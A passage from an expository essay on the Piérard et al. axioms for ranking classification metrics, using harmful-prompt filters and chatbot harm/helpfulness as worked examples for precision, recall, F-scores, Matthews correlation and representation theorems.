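Piérard and colleagues discuss a milder case in information retrieval, the task of finding documents that match a query. Their experiment restarts with a new query whenever the system returns nothing and there was nothing to find. Suppose one system never causes a restart and another causes one half the time. If a coin toss chooses between them for each query, the first system produces two thirds of the recorded outcomes. The result is still a weighted average of the two performances, so the axiom still makes sense, but the weights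 differ from the coin's probabilities. Recording "nothing to find" as a separate outcome instead of restarting removes this difference.

A single run per trial isn't enough if people react to the system. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (Geary and Gouk, 2025) studies applicants who know how a classifier works and can, with some effort, change their data to be accepted. In one example, unqualified applicants lie between two groups of qualified ones. After everyone adapts, the best single cut-off misclassifies 61% of cases, while an even mixture of two cut-offs misclassifies 50%. The applicants know the mixture but not which cut-off they will face, and the unqualified ones can get past only one of the two. The mixture beats both of its cut-offs because it changes how applicants behave. On three real datasets, mixtures of two decision trees also beat the best single tree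 when changing one's data was neither very easy nor very hard.

### Objections to the premise

Some operators would never deploy a mixture, even if the premise holds. Under a randomized classifier, the same person may get different decisions on different days, which seems unfair. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) notes that some applications may need a deterministic classifier even if it is less accurate. These operators could argue that the geometric mean ranks every system they would consider, so how it ranks mixtures is irrelevant.

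One reply is that the same arithmetic applies even when nobody randomises. If an organiser pools two test sets, a system's performance on the pooled set is a weighted average of its performances on the separate sets. Suppose a filter behaves like the cautious filter above on English prompts and like the aggressive one on French prompts. If both sets are balanced and equally large, its Matthews coefficient is 0.333 in each language but only 0.200 overall. Entrants can also submit mixtures to a leaderboard, even if its organiser would not deploy one. Under the geometric mean, an entrant with two mediocre filters could rank higher by submitting a coin toss between them.

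A stronger objection is that a mixture may be better or worse than its components for some purposes. Suppose a regulator requires both recall and true negative rate to be at least 0.7. The filter with recall 0.9 and true negative rate 0.6 fails, and so does the filter with these values swapped, but their even mixture passes with 0.75 on both. A user who wants balanced performance on the two kinds of prompts has a reason to prefer the mixture, and the third axiom forbids any score that reflects this preference.

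The Matthews coefficient has a similar defence. A flag from the cautious filter proves that a prompt is harmful, and a pass from the aggressive filter proves that a prompt is harmless. If nobody records which filter ran, neither a flag nor a pass from the mixture is proof, so the mixture's decisions are less useful as evidence than those of either filter.

The axiom is therefore most convincing when a system's value comes from its individual decisions. Every decision of a mixture is then one that a component would have made, and choosing between components at random can't add or remove value on average. The axiom is less convincing when users care about a system's overall rates, or about what they can infer from its decisions.

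### The three axioms together

As Piérard and colleagues point out, a constant score satisfies all three axioms, so the axioms do not contradict each other. It satisfies the second because nothing is better than anything else, and the third because every mixture is equivalent to its components.

At the opposite extreme, a score that is undefined for every performance also satisfies the axioms. It makes no two different performances comparable. The second axiom allows incomparable pairs, and the third then applies only when Π contains a single performance, which mixing leaves unchanged. The axioms therefore do not require a ranking to distinguish any systems.

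The three axioms also do not determine which score to use when useful scores rank systems differently. Precision and recall both satisfy the axioms but rank A, B and C in opposite orders.

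## Ranking scores and the common metrics that pass or fail

Precision and recall belong to an infinite family of scores that satisfy all three axioms for mixtures. Piérard and colleagues define the whole family with one formula, in which the user sets a weight for each outcome.

### Importance and the ranking score

The weight of an outcome is its importance, I. It can be zero but not negative, and at least one outcome must have positive importance. The task determines satisfaction, while importance depends on the application. For example, a missed harmful prompt has a satisfaction of 0 for everyone who runs a content filter, but a children's service may give it more importance than a team of security researchers would.

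The ranking score R_I is the expected value of importance times satisfaction, divided by the expected importance:

R_I(P) = Σ I(ω)S(ω)P(ω) / Σ I(ω)P(ω)

Both sums run over all outcomes ω. The domain of R_I is the set of performances with a nonzero denominator, meaning that at least one outcome with positive importance can occur.

Since the content filter's satisfaction is 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a mistake, the numerator is the weighted sum of correct decisions, and the denominator is the weighted sum of all decisions. Four choices of weights give the familiar scores. The calculations below can use counts out of 1,000 prompts because the factor of 1,000 cancels.

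| Score | I(tp) | I(tn) | I(fp) | I(fn) | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| accuracy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 960/1000 = 0.960 | 955/1000 = 0.955 |
| recall | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 80/100 = 0.800 | 60/100 = 0.600 |
| precision | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 80/100 = 0.800 | 60/65 = 0.923 |
| F1 | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ | 80/(80 + 10 + 10) = 0.800 | 60/(60 + 2.5 + 20) = 0.727 |

Piérard and colleagues warn against guessing the weights from the usual formulas. Accuracy, for example, gives all four outcomes the same importance, but it can be written as P(tp) + P(tn), which seems to ignore mistakes, or as 1 − P(fp) − P(fn), which seems to ignore correct decisions.

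An operator can also choose weights that match no named score. If a missed harmful prompt counts five times as much as any other outcome, A ranks first with 960/1080, or 0.889, followed by C (0.865), B (0.823) and D (0.643). If a false alarm counts five times as much instead, the order is B (0.936), D (0.900), A (0.889) and C (0.662). D does well here because it flags nothing and so raises no false alarms.

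### Why ranking scores satisfy the axioms

The first axiom requires a preorder, and every score induces one.

R_I is a weighted average of satisfaction, in which outcome ω has weight I(ω)P(ω) / Σ I(ω)P(ω). Outcomes that cannot occur have zero weight, so R_I lies between the lowest and highest satisfaction of the outcomes that can occur. This is the sufficient condition for the second axiom.

For the third axiom, write N(P) for the numerator and D(P) for the denominator. Both are sums of probabilities times constants, so the numerator of a mixture is the weighted average of its components' numerators, and the same holds for the denominator. If every component has a positive denominator, so does the mixture, which proves closure. If the mixture uses component i with probability λᵢ, its score is:

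Σ λᵢN(Pᵢ) / Σ λᵢD(Pᵢ) = Σ λᵢD(Pᵢ)R_I(Pᵢ) / Σ λᵢD(Pᵢ)

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the components' scores, so it lies between the lowest and the highest. For precision, for example, D(P) is the share of prompts that a filter flags, which is 0.100 for A and 0.065 for B. An even mixture therefore gives A's precision a weight of 0.100/0.165, or 60.6%, and B's a weight of 39.4%. The weighted average is 84.8%, the same as the direct calculation.

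### Ranking scores as accuracy after filtering

R_I can also be interpreted without weighted sums. Piérard and colleagues prove that if we run the experiment, keep the outcome with a probability proportional to its importance, and otherwise start again, R_I is the expected satisfaction of the outcome we keep. For a two-class filter, this is the accuracy on the kept outcomes.

Under F1, the importances add up to 2, so dividing them by 2 gives a probability of ½ for keeping a true positive, ¼ for keeping a false positive or a false negative, and 0 for keeping a true negative. Of filter A's 1,000 outcomes, we expect to keep 40 true positives, 5 false positives and 5 false negatives. The accuracy on those 50 is 0.8, which is A's F1. For B, we expect to keep 30 true positives, 1.25 false positives and 10 false negatives, which gives an accuracy of 0.727.

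The same reading explains undefined scores. Under precision, only flagged prompts survive. D flags none, so the experiment restarts forever.

### Which weights affect the order

Multiplying all four importances by the same number does not change R_I at all. When satisfaction is 0 or 1, there is a further freedom. R_I rises exactly when the following ratio rises:

R_I / (1 − R_I) = weighted share of correct decisions / weighted share of mistakes

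To get each weighted share, multiply the probability of each outcome by its importance and add up the results.

Making both kinds of mistake ten times as important divides the ratio by ten for every filter, so the values change and the order does not. As long as some correct outcome and some mistake have a positive importance, the order depends on only two numbers:

- a, the true positives' share of the importance of correct decisions: I(tp) / (I(tp) + I(tn))
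- b, the false negatives' share of the importance of mistakes: I(fn) / (I(fp) + I(fn))

Precision has a = 1 and b = 0, recall has a = 1 and b = 1, and accuracy has ½ for both. F1 has a = 1 and b = ½. Intersection over union gives an importance of 1 to everything except true negatives, so it has the same a and b as F1. This also explains why the two always rank systems identically.

Importance and cost can rank systems differently. Suppose a miss costs five units and a false alarm one. A filter with 10 misses and a filter with 50 false alarms both cost 50 units. If misses have five times the importance of other outcomes, R_I ranks the first filter higher, because it also makes 990 correct decisions against 950. An operator who cares only about known costs can instead set the satisfaction to −5 for a miss, −1 for a false alarm and 0 for a correct decision. With equal importances, R_I is then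 minus the average cost. This changes the task as well as the weights, since a miss is now a worse outcome than a false alarm under the second axiom.

### The test of common metrics

In their *Foundations* paper, Piérard and colleagues tested 27 scores drawn from a 2017 review of two-class metrics. Each score went through three tests:

1. Does its ordering satisfy the second axiom?
2. Is a mixture's score never higher than that of its best component?
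3. Is a mixture's score never lower than that of its worst component?

The tests covered three settings: all performances, performances with 20% positive cases, and performances with 50% positive cases. The last two correspond to leaderboards where every system runs on the same test set.

They also measured how closely each score can agree with a ranking score, using Kendall's rank correlation, written τ. Without ties, τ is the share of pairs that two scores put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1, and reversed rankings, such as those of A, B and C by precision and by recall, give −1. For scores that rise or fall strictly with some ranking score, τ follows from theory. For the others, they searched over the weights for the highest and lowest τ on about 6,550 performances spread evenly over each setting.

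Eight scores, all of them ranking scores, pass every test in every setting: accuracy, precision, recall, the true negative rate, the negative predictive value (the precision of "harmless" decisions), F1, F0.5 (which gives recall less weight than F1 does), and F2 (which gives it more).

Six scores pass only when the class priors are fixed. They are balanced accuracy (the average of recall and the true negative rate), informedness (twice the balanced accuracy minus one), Cohen's kappa, the positive likelihood ratio, the probability of a true positive, and the probability of a true negative.

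Pooling test sets exposes a problem with balanced accuracy. Suppose a filter flags everything on a set that is 90% harmful and nothing on an equally large set that is 10% harmful. Its balanced accuracy is 0.5 on each set, no better than chance. On the pooled set, it catches 90% of the harmful prompts and passes 90% of the harmless ones, so its balanced accuracy is 0.9. Kappa rises from 0 on each set to 0.8 on the pooled set, while accuracy is 0.9 on all three.

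With fixed priors, the problem disappears because balanced accuracy is a ranking score. It weights the outcomes tp and fn by the share of harmless prompts, and tn and fp by the share of harmful prompts. On the 1,000 prompts, each harmful prompt therefore counts nine times as much as each harmless one. With the same priors, kappa is a linear function of a ranking score that gives both mistakes the same importance but a true positive 81 times the importance of a true negative. If half the prompts are harmful, kappa ranks filters exactly as accuracy does.

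The remaining 13 scores fail even with fixed priors, for different reasons. Several, including the error rate and the false positive rate, fail only because lower values are better, and reversing the sign would fix them. Chance accuracy passes on balanced data, but only because it is constant there. Mixtures cause a more serious problem for the geometric mean of recall and the true negative rate, the Matthews correlation, markedness (precision plus negative predictive value minus one), the odds ratio and d′ (an index of sensitivity).

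Markedness and the odds ratio can fail on the same pair of filters. The odds ratio is P(tp)P(tn) / (P(fp)P(fn)). With equally many harmful and harmless prompts:

| System | Recall | False positive rate | Markedness | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first filter | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.476 | 9 |
| second filter | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.476 | 9 |
| even mixture | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.400 | 5.4 |

A failed test need not mean a very different ranking. For each score, the table below gives the highest τ with any ranking score.

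| Score | All performances | 20% positive | 50% positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| balanced accuracy | 0.713 | 1 | 1 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.697 | 1 | 1 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.746 | 0.944 | 0.963 |
| markedness | 0.713 | 0.887 | 0.913 |
| odds ratio | 0.671 | 0.894 | 0.892 |
| geometric mean | 0.653 | 0.831 | 0.830 |

A τ of 0.963 means that the two scores order fewer than 2% of pairs differently. On a balanced test set, an organiser who replaced the Matthews correlation with the closest ranking score would therefore change few positions. But the 6,550 performances include very poor ones, which rank below the good ones under almost any score. The share of pairs ordered differently could be larger on a leaderboard, where entries are often close together.

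Two scores with a τ of 1 can also differ in domain. With fixed priors, the positive likelihood ratio ranks filters in the same order as precision, but it is undefined for every filter with no false alarms, including the perfect one.

### Averaging over classes

When a task has more than two classes, evaluators often treat each class in turn as the positive one and combine the results. Macro-averaging calculates a score for each class and takes the mean. Micro-averaging adds up the counts for all classes and then calculates a single score. Piérard and colleagues warn that, apart from accuracy, the micro-averaged versions of the eight scores that always pass violate the second axiom, and the macro-averaged versions violate the third.

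The warning about macro-averaging is right for macro F1, even with only two classes. On a balanced test set, a filter that never flags and a filter that always flags each have an F1 of 0 on one class and 2/3 on the other, so each has a macro F1 of 1/3. Choosing between them by a coin toss for each item gives an F1 of 1/2 on both classes, so the mixture's macro F1 is 1/2, higher than either filter's. Macro recall, which is balanced accuracy extended to more classes, is safer. With fixed priors it is a weighted sum of probabilities, so a mixture's value is the weighted average of its components' values.

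The warning about micro-averaging does not hold under the usual definition, the one that Gösgens, Zhiyanov and colleagues (2022), in *Good Classification Measures and How to Find Them*, spell out. Suppose a classifier assigns each of n items to one of m classes and gets c of them right. Each mistake is a false negative for one class and a false positive for another, so the totals are:

- true positives: c
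- false negatives: n − c
- false positives: n − c
- true negatives: (m − 2)n + c

Micro-averaged precision, recall and F1 all equal c/n, which is the accuracy. The micro-averaged true negative rate and negative predictive value equal (m − 2 + c/n) / (m − 1), which rises with accuracy. All of these scores satisfy the second axiom, but they are redundant because they rank classifiers exactly as accuracy does.

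### Rival lists of axioms

Other researchers have also written down what a good metric must do, and their lists favour different metrics.

Sebastiani (2015), in *An axiomatically derived measure for the evaluation of classification algorithms*, finds that F1 violates several of the properties on his list and proposes a score, K, that has them all. As *Selecting a classification performance measure* (2024) explains, K equals informedness when the test set contains both classes. It equals twice the true negative rate minus one when there are no positive cases, and twice the recall minus one when there are no negative cases, so it is defined for any test set. On the 900 harmless prompts, where recall is undefined for every filter, D has a K of 1 and A has a K of 0.956.

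On the full set of 1,000 prompts, K is 0.800 for C, 0.778 for A, 0.594 for B and 0 for D. Replacing F1 with K, as Sebastiani recommends, would move C from third place to first. However, F1 satisfies the axioms of Piérard and colleagues in every setting, while informedness satisfies them only when the priors are fixed.

Gösgens and colleagues treat a metric as a measure of similarity between two lists of labels, the true ones and the predicted ones. They check commonly used metrics against a longer list of properties. For two classes, the main results are:

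| Property | Accuracy | F1 | Balanced accuracy | Kappa | Matthews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| only perfect decisions reach the maximum | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| all completely wrong decisions, and no others, share one minimum | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| swapping the two classes changes nothing | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| swapping labels and decisions changes nothing | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
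| correcting a mistake raises the score | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| adding a correct decision or removing a mistake raises the score | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| random decisions get the same average score, however many are positive | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| a linear transformation turns the score into a distance | yes | no | no | no | no |

Gösgens and colleagues prove that no metric can have both of the last two properties, constant baseline and distance. The Matthews correlation has every property in the table except distance. Precision and recall fail in the first row. For example, a filter can reach a precision of 1 by flagging a single harmful prompt and missing the rest.

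Piérard and colleagues thus reject the metric that does best in this table, even at fixed priors. This is partly because some of these properties concern the numbers and don't affect the ranking. For example, intersection over union has the distance property and F1 lacks it, although the two always rank systems identically. The incompatibility theorem also concerns the numbers rather than the ranking. Gösgens and colleagues point out that the arccosine of the Matthews correlation is a distance. It falls strictly as the correlation rises, so counting smaller distances as better gives the same ranking as the correlation itself, which has a constant baseline. A score with the distance property and another with a constant baseline can therefore produce the same ranking.

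Constant baseline, the requirement that all random filters tie, does matter for rankings. On the 1,000 prompts, a filter that flags at random has an F1 of about 0.02 if it flags 1% of them and about 0.17 if it flags half, so anyone who accepts the requirement has a reason to reject F1. But the requirement does not conflict with mixtures, since balanced accuracy and kappa meet it and also pass the three axioms at fixed priors.

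Davide Chicco and Giuseppe Jurman have made the best-known case for the Matthews correlation. In 2023 they argued that it should replace ROC AUC as the standard metric for two-class classification. Their main argument is that a high value requires good results on all four basic rates: recall, the true negative rate, precision and the negative predictive value. This follows from the formula, because the coefficient is never higher than the square root of the product of the four rates. A value of 0.9 therefore means that every rate is at least 0.81. Balanced accuracy doesn't guarantee this, since it is 0.9 for filter C even though half of C's flags are wrong.

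This is a strong argument against relying on accuracy or F1 alone, but we can accept it and keep the third axiom. When kappa is positive, it is never higher than the Matthews correlation, because both have the numerator tp × tn − fp × fn, but kappa divides it by the arithmetic mean of two products and the Matthews correlation divides it by their geometric mean. A kappa of 0.9 therefore also guarantees that all four rates are at least 0.81. On a fixed test set, kappa gives the protection that Chicco and Jurman want and also ranks mixtures sensibly.

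The more basic objection is to a universal list of required properties. *Selecting a classification performance measure* argues, against Sebastiani, that the problem and the aims of the study determine which properties a metric needs. The axioms of Piérard and colleagues are partly compatible with this view, since the user still chooses the importances. But their third axiom is still a substantive requirement, and a user who wants balanced rates for their own sake may reasonably reject it.

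### Whether ranking scores are the only valid orderings

Economists arrived at the same formula decades earlier. In 1983 Chew Soo Hong proposed weighted utility, a theory of how people choose between lotteries, to account for choices that expected utility cannot explain. The value of a lottery that gives prize x with probability p(x) is:

V(p) = Σ w(x)u(x)p(x) / Σ w(x)p(x)

If we read prizes as outcomes, the utility u as satisfaction and the weight w as importance, this is R_I. The main formal difference is that Chew's weights are positive, so every lottery has a value, whereas an importance can be zero, which can leave some performances without a score.

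The third axiom also has a counterpart in betweenness, a property of the preferences Eddie Dekel studied in 1986. Betweenness means that if one lottery is better than another, any genuine mixture of the two is worse than the first and better than the second. The third axiom is slightly weaker because under it a mixture can tie with its best component but not beat it.

That gap shows that some valid orderings do not come from any ranking score. Accuracy rounded to one decimal place gives one such ordering. It satisfies all three axioms because a mixture's accuracy lies between those of its components and rounding never reverses the order of two accuracies. But no ranking score induces this ordering, because with a fixed test set a ranking score is either constant or varies continuously between its values, while rounded accuracy changes in steps.

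Requiring strict betweenness would exclude rounding, but other orderings would remain. For a ranking score, the performances with value v satisfy:

Σ I(ω)(S(ω) − v)P(ω) = 0

Dekel's more general preferences correspond to letting the weights depend on v. For example, on test sets that are 10% harmful, we could rank filters by informedness if they are better than chance and by kappa if they are worse. Both scores are zero for random filters, so the combined score has no jump there. This ordering satisfies all three axioms, but no single set of importances gives it, because the weights on outcomes differ above and below chance.

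Weighted utility needs one more condition, which Chew called weak substitution. Suppose P and Q are equivalent, and an operator mixes each with a third system. For any probability of using P, there must be a probability of using Q that makes the two mixtures equivalent, and it must be the same for every third system. Ranking scores meet this condition because the adjustment from one probability to the other depends only on the denominators of P and Q. Conversely, suppose satisfaction is 0 or 1. Then a continuous ordering must come from a ranking score with positive importances if it compares all performances, does not tie them all, and satisfies betweenness, the second axiom and weak substitution.

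The extra orderings may not be useful. Piérard and colleagues found that every score that passed their test, except the constant one, correlated perfectly with a ranking score. They conclude only that the family covers "at least a broad part of the needs", and rounding is the most practical exception.

### Compromises between two scores

An organiser who values both precision and recall usually averages them, but the average of two valid scores may be invalid. On the 1,000 prompts, take one filter that flags a single harmful prompt and nothing else, and another that flags everything:

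| System | Precision | Recall | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| flags one harmful prompt | 1 | 0.010 | 0.505 |
| flags everything | 0.100 | 1 | 0.550 |
| even mixture | 0.101 | 0.505 | 0.303 |

The mixture is worse than both components, which violates the third axiom. The geometric mean of precision and recall fails too. The harmonic mean works because precision and recall have the same numerator, P(tp), so averaging their reciprocals averages their denominators. The result, F1, is again a ranking score, and so are the weighted versions, called F_β. A larger β gives recall more weight. F_β equals precision when β = 0 and approaches recall as β grows.

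F1 can be a valid ranking score without being a fair compromise between precision and recall. Piérard and colleagues show that F1 can rank systems exactly as one of the two does, regardless of the other. With fixed priors, the rankings in this family differ only in the value of β² times the ratio of positive to negative cases, which is zero for precision and infinite for recall. For F1, this value is about 0.01 when 1% of cases are positive, which is close to precision, and 99 when 99% are positive, which is close to recall.

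They define the best compromise by counting swaps. As β rises from zero, the ranking by F_β changes from the precision ranking to the recall ranking, one swap of neighbouring systems at a time and without detours. The best compromise is the ranking halfway along. Two systems swap when β² equals:

−(1/precision₁ − 1/precision₂) / (1/recall₁ − 1/recall₂)

If this value is negative for a pair, the pair never swaps, because precision and recall rank it in the same order. The best β² is the median of the other values.

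For A, B and C, the swaps come at three values:

| β² | Ranking |
|---|---|
| below 0.4 | B, A, C (as by precision) |
| 0.4 to 1.65 | A, B, C |
| 1.65 to 5.4 | A, C, B |
| above 5.4 | C, A, B (as by recall) |

The median is 1.65, where B and C tie, and the rankings on either side of it are equally good compromises. F1 has β² = 1, so in this case it gives one of those two rankings.

It did less well on a real leaderboard. The CADA-RRE challenge asked teams to predict from X-ray images which brain aneurysms had ruptured. The organisers ranked entries by F2 because they considered finding the dangerous aneurysms more important than avoiding false alarms. Piérard and colleagues analysed the 16 distinct pairs of precision and recall among the 29 entries then on the leaderboard. Depending on β, these 16 systems can appear in 44 different orders. From β = 1.508 upwards, the order is the same as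 ranking by recall alone, so precision had no effect on the F2 ranking. The best compromise is β = 0.426. Even an organiser who wants recall to count four times as much as precision in the ranking should use β = 0.914, which is below the β = 1 of F1.

The best β varies a lot between datasets. Across the 53 videos of the CDnet 2014 benchmark, with about 60 methods each, it ranged from 0.29 to 22.79. Precision and recall agreed on the order of about 62% of the pairs of methods. On the rest, F1 chose the same order as the best compromise about 78% of the time on average, but only 52% of the time on the worst video, barely above the 50% that precision or recall alone always scores. Setting β² to the average number of false positives divided by the average number of false negatives raised the average agreement to about 90%.

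In their 2026 paper on tradeoffs, Piérard and colleagues extend the method to any two ranking scores when the priors are fixed. Once the importances are suitably rescaled, which leaves both rankings unchanged, the compromises between two scores are the weighted averages of their importances. The swaps again happen one at a time, and the median swap is the midpoint. The calculation takes less than a second even for 1,000 systems. They compared the method with the arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means on random performances with 1% positive cases. None of the means found the best compromise, and many scored close to 50%.

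Weighting two rates equally can give a ranking that isn't halfway between theirs, as the four filters show. Recall ranks them C, A, B, D, and the true negative rate ranks them in the reverse order. Balanced accuracy gives each rate a weight of one half, but it ranks the filters exactly as recall does because they differ much more in recall than in true negative rate. As recall's weight rises from 0 to 1, the six pairs of filters swap places at weights of 0.009, 0.027, 0.077, 0.100, 0.239 and 0.438. The halfway ranking, A, B, D, C, comes after three swaps, so it needs a weight between 0.077 and 0.100. Accuracy gives recall a weight of exactly 0.100, which ties C and D and otherwise gives the same order as the halfway ranking.

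The median depends on which systems take part, so a new entry can change the weights and reverse the order of two older entries. Each set of weights gives a valid ordering, but a leaderboard that recalculates the weights after every submission loses the stability that the first axiom was meant to provide. Piérard and colleagues suggest choosing the weights in advance from a reference distribution of performances, since organisers often have to announce their score before they see any results. The best compromise between recall and the true negative rate then depends on the distribution chosen. It is close to balanced accuracy if performances are spread evenly, and close to accuracy if all the systems are good.

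The halfway point is also only a default. It balances two rankings without accounting for the harm caused by a missed prompt or a false alarm. An operator who knows which mistakes matter more can set the importances directly instead.

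## Which orderings a single score can represent

A score represents an ordering if it induces exactly that ordering. Every score induces a preorder, but some preorders cannot be represented by any score. This matters when an organiser starts with a rule, such as "safety first, then capability", and looks for a score to express it. Whether one exists depends on how many performances the rule has to order and which pairs it leaves incomparable.

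### Finite sets

If a rule is a total preorder on a finite set of performances, some score represents it. One such score counts, for each performance, how many in the set are worse than or equivalent to it, including itself. For example, if filters that miss fewer harmful prompts rank higher, C gets 4, A gets 3, B gets 2 and D gets 1.

The proof has two cases:

- If P₁ ≲ P₂, transitivity means that every performance counted for P₁ also counts for P₂, so P₁'s score is no larger.
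- If P₁ ≲ P₂ fails, then P₂ ≲ P₁ because the preorder is total. Every performance counted for P₂ then counts for P₁ too. P₁ also counts itself, which P₂ does not, so P₁'s score is larger.

The scores depend on which systems are compared. If a new filter is added and ranks between A and B, A's score rises from 3 to 4, although the order of the old filters stays the same. A score of 3 on one leaderboard therefore can't be compared with a 3 on another.

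A similar method works for countable sets, whose members can be arranged in a list, possibly an endless one. The nth performance on the list gets a weight of 1/2ⁿ, and the score adds up these weights instead of counting performances. Finite test sets produce only probabilities that are ratios of whole numbers, and there are countably many such performances. A score can therefore represent any total preorder on these performances, though it may differ sharply between nearly identical ones.

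### The Cantor–Debreu condition

True probabilities can be any real numbers from 0 to 1, so the set of all performances is uncountable. The condition for this case builds on Georg Cantor's work on ordered sets and a 1954 theorem by the economist Gérard Debreu. Gorno and Monteiro (2025), in *Existence of Richter-Peleg Representation for General Preferences*, use it as the starting point for a more general theory. A total preorder has a score exactly when there is a countable set of reference performances such that:

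whenever P₁ is worse than P₂, some reference Z satisfies P₁ ≲ Z ≲ P₂

A single score can represent an ordering only if some list of reference performances separates every worse performance from every better one. For the real numbers, the fractions form such a list, because there is a fraction between any two real numbers. Ranking by accuracy meets the condition if the list has one performance for each accuracy that is a fraction.

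To build a score from the list, we give the nth reference a weight of 1/2ⁿ. P's score counts that weight twice if the reference is worse than P, once if it is equivalent to P, and not at all otherwise. Suppose P₁ is worse than P₂, with a reference Z between them. If Z is equivalent to P₁, its weight counts once for P₁ and twice for P₂. Otherwise Z is better than P₁, so its weight counts at least once for P₂ and not at all for P₁. Every other reference adds at least as much to P₂'s score as to P₁'s, so P₂'s score is higher.

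Conversely, any score gives such a list. For each interval between two fractions, choose a performance whose score lies in it, if there is one. These performances separate every pair except those with no score between theirs. The gap between the scores of such a pair contains a fraction that no other gap contains, so there are countably many gaps. Adding one performance from the lower edge of each gap completes the list.

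Debreu also showed that a total preorder on performances with finitely many outcomes has a continuous score if the preorder is continuous. A preorder is continuous if, whenever every performance in a converging sequence is at least as good as a given performance P, the sequence's limit is too, and likewise for "at most as good".

### Fewest harmful outcomes first, then capability

Suppose a chatbot's answer to each prompt is harmful, a refusal or helpful, with probability h of being harmful and c of being helpful. The harm-first rule ranks the chatbot with the smaller h higher, and if both have the same h, it ranks the one with the larger c higher. This kind of ordering is called lexicographic because dictionaries order words the same way, using later letters only when the earlier ones match.

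The rule is a total preorder, but no real-valued score represents it when h and c vary continuously. To prove this, suppose that a score X does. For every h from 0 to 0.5, compare two chatbots with that same h:

- L_h never gives a helpful answer, so c = 0.
- H_h gives a helpful answer half the time, so c = 0.5.

H_h is better than L_h, so X(L_h) < X(H_h), and there is an open interval between the two scores. If h′ is larger than h, then H_h′ is worse than L_h because it gives more harmful answers. So X(H_h′) < X(L_h), and the whole interval for h′ lies below the interval for h.

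The intervals never overlap and each contains a fraction, so we can match each value of h with a different fraction. This is impossible because there are uncountably many values of h but only countably many fractions. Gorno and Monteiro give this argument for lexicographic preferences on a square.

Giving harm a very large weight does not avoid the problem, because at any weight, a gain in helpful answers can outweigh a small enough difference in harm. Under the score c − 1000h, a chatbot whose harmful rate is 0.01 percentage points higher loses 0.1, but it more than makes up for this if its rate of helpful answers is 11 percentage points higher.

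No score represents the harm-first rule, but the rule satisfies all three axioms of Piérard and colleagues if satisfaction is 0 for harm, 0.5 for a refusal and 1 for help. The second axiom holds because a chatbot that never helps cannot beat one that never harms. For the third, suppose that no component of a mixture is better than a reference chatbot. The mixture's harmful rate is then at least the reference's, and the two are equal only if every component has that same rate. In that case no component helps more than the reference does, so the mixture doesn't either. The other parts of the axiom follow in the same way. Using a score is therefore a convenient way to satisfy the axioms, but it isn't necessary.

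### A harm-first score for a finite test

On a test set of 1,000 prompts, the rule does have a simple score. Let H be the number of harmful answers and U the number of helpful ones:

X = U − 1000H

If two chatbots give the same number of harmful answers, H, the one with more helpful answers, U, ranks higher. If one has a larger H, it has at least one harmful answer and so at most 999 helpful ones. Its lead in U is therefore at most 999, but each extra harmful answer lowers its score by 1,000, so it ranks lower.

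| Chatbot | Harmful | Helpful | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| L | 1 | 950 | −50 |
| M | 2 | 980 | −1,020 |

K wins although it refuses 70% of the prompts. A program could produce the same list by sorting on two columns, without computing a score.

The weight of 1,000 works only for a test of this size. On a million prompts, 1,001 extra helpful answers would outweigh one extra harmful answer, so the organiser would have to raise the weight to a million.

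The rule also makes the ranking very sensitive to chance. Suppose two chatbots each give harmful answers 0.1% of the time, one is clearly more helpful, and each runs on its own random sample of 1,000 prompts. Their harmful counts differ about 69% of the time, so the less helpful chatbot ranks first about 35% of the time. A larger test is better at detecting a real difference in harm, but when the true rates are equal, it makes helpfulness even less likely to decide the ranking. With a million prompts each, the counts differ more than 99% of the time, and the ranking is close to a coin toss.

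A safety threshold is less sensitive. An organiser could rank chatbots by c, but place all those with a harmful rate above 0.1% below the rest. A score of c for chatbots that pass and c − 2 for those that fail represents this ordering, even when the rates are continuous. But the rule breaks the third axiom. Suppose one chatbot is never harmful and helps 30% of the time, and another is harmful 0.15% of the time and helps 90% of the time. A coin toss between them is harmful 0.075% of the time and helps 60% of the time, so it passes and ranks above both.

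### Orderings from partially defined scores

A score need not be defined for every performance, so some orderings with incomparable pairs also come from scores. A preorder is induced by a score exactly when there is a set of performances, the block, such that:

- within the block, the preorder is total and meets the Cantor–Debreu condition
- every performance outside the block is comparable only with itself

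If a score induces the preorder, the systems it scores form the block. Conversely, if such a block exists, the Cantor–Debreu condition ensures that it has a score, and leaving that score undefined for all other systems reproduces the preorder.

A single score can represent an ordering only if all the results belong to one block, within which any two can be compared. Suppose an organiser ranks filters by precision but compares them only if their test sets have the same share of harmful prompts. Results at 10% harmful form one block and results at 20% form another. This rule is sensible, but no single score can represent it, because a score defined on both blocks would also make results comparable across them.

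The more performances there are, the smaller the share of preorders that a score can induce:

| Performances | Preorders | Induced by a score | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29 | 23 | 79% |
| 4 | 355 | 146 | 41% |
| 5 | 6,942 | 1,077 | 16% |
| 6 | 209,527 | 9,360 | 4% |

### Why no score reproduces the two-rate rule

The two-rate rule is a rule of thumb that compares filters by both recall (the true positive rate) and the true negative rate. It leaves A and B incomparable because A is higher on one rate and B is higher on the other.

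Suppose that a score X induces the rule. A perfect filter is better than both A and B, and two different performances are comparable only if both have a score, so A and B each have a score. Since X(A) and X(B) are real numbers, one is at most the other, so A and B are comparable, which contradicts the rule.

The argument holds even without a perfect filter, because A and B each also beat some weaker filter. So an undefined score, which isolates D under precision, can't explain why A and B are incomparable here.

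Piérard and colleagues point out that analysts who plot precision against recall reach different verdicts from those who plot the two rates, even though both plots contain the same information when class priors are fixed. Filter C catches 90 harmful prompts and raises 90 false alarms, while filter G catches none and raises ten. The two-rate rule leaves them incomparable because G has the higher true negative rate. The precision-recall rule ranks C above G because C is better on both measures. Like the two-rate rule, it leaves A and B incomparable while ranking a perfect filter above both, so no single score represents it either.

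### Several scores that must agree

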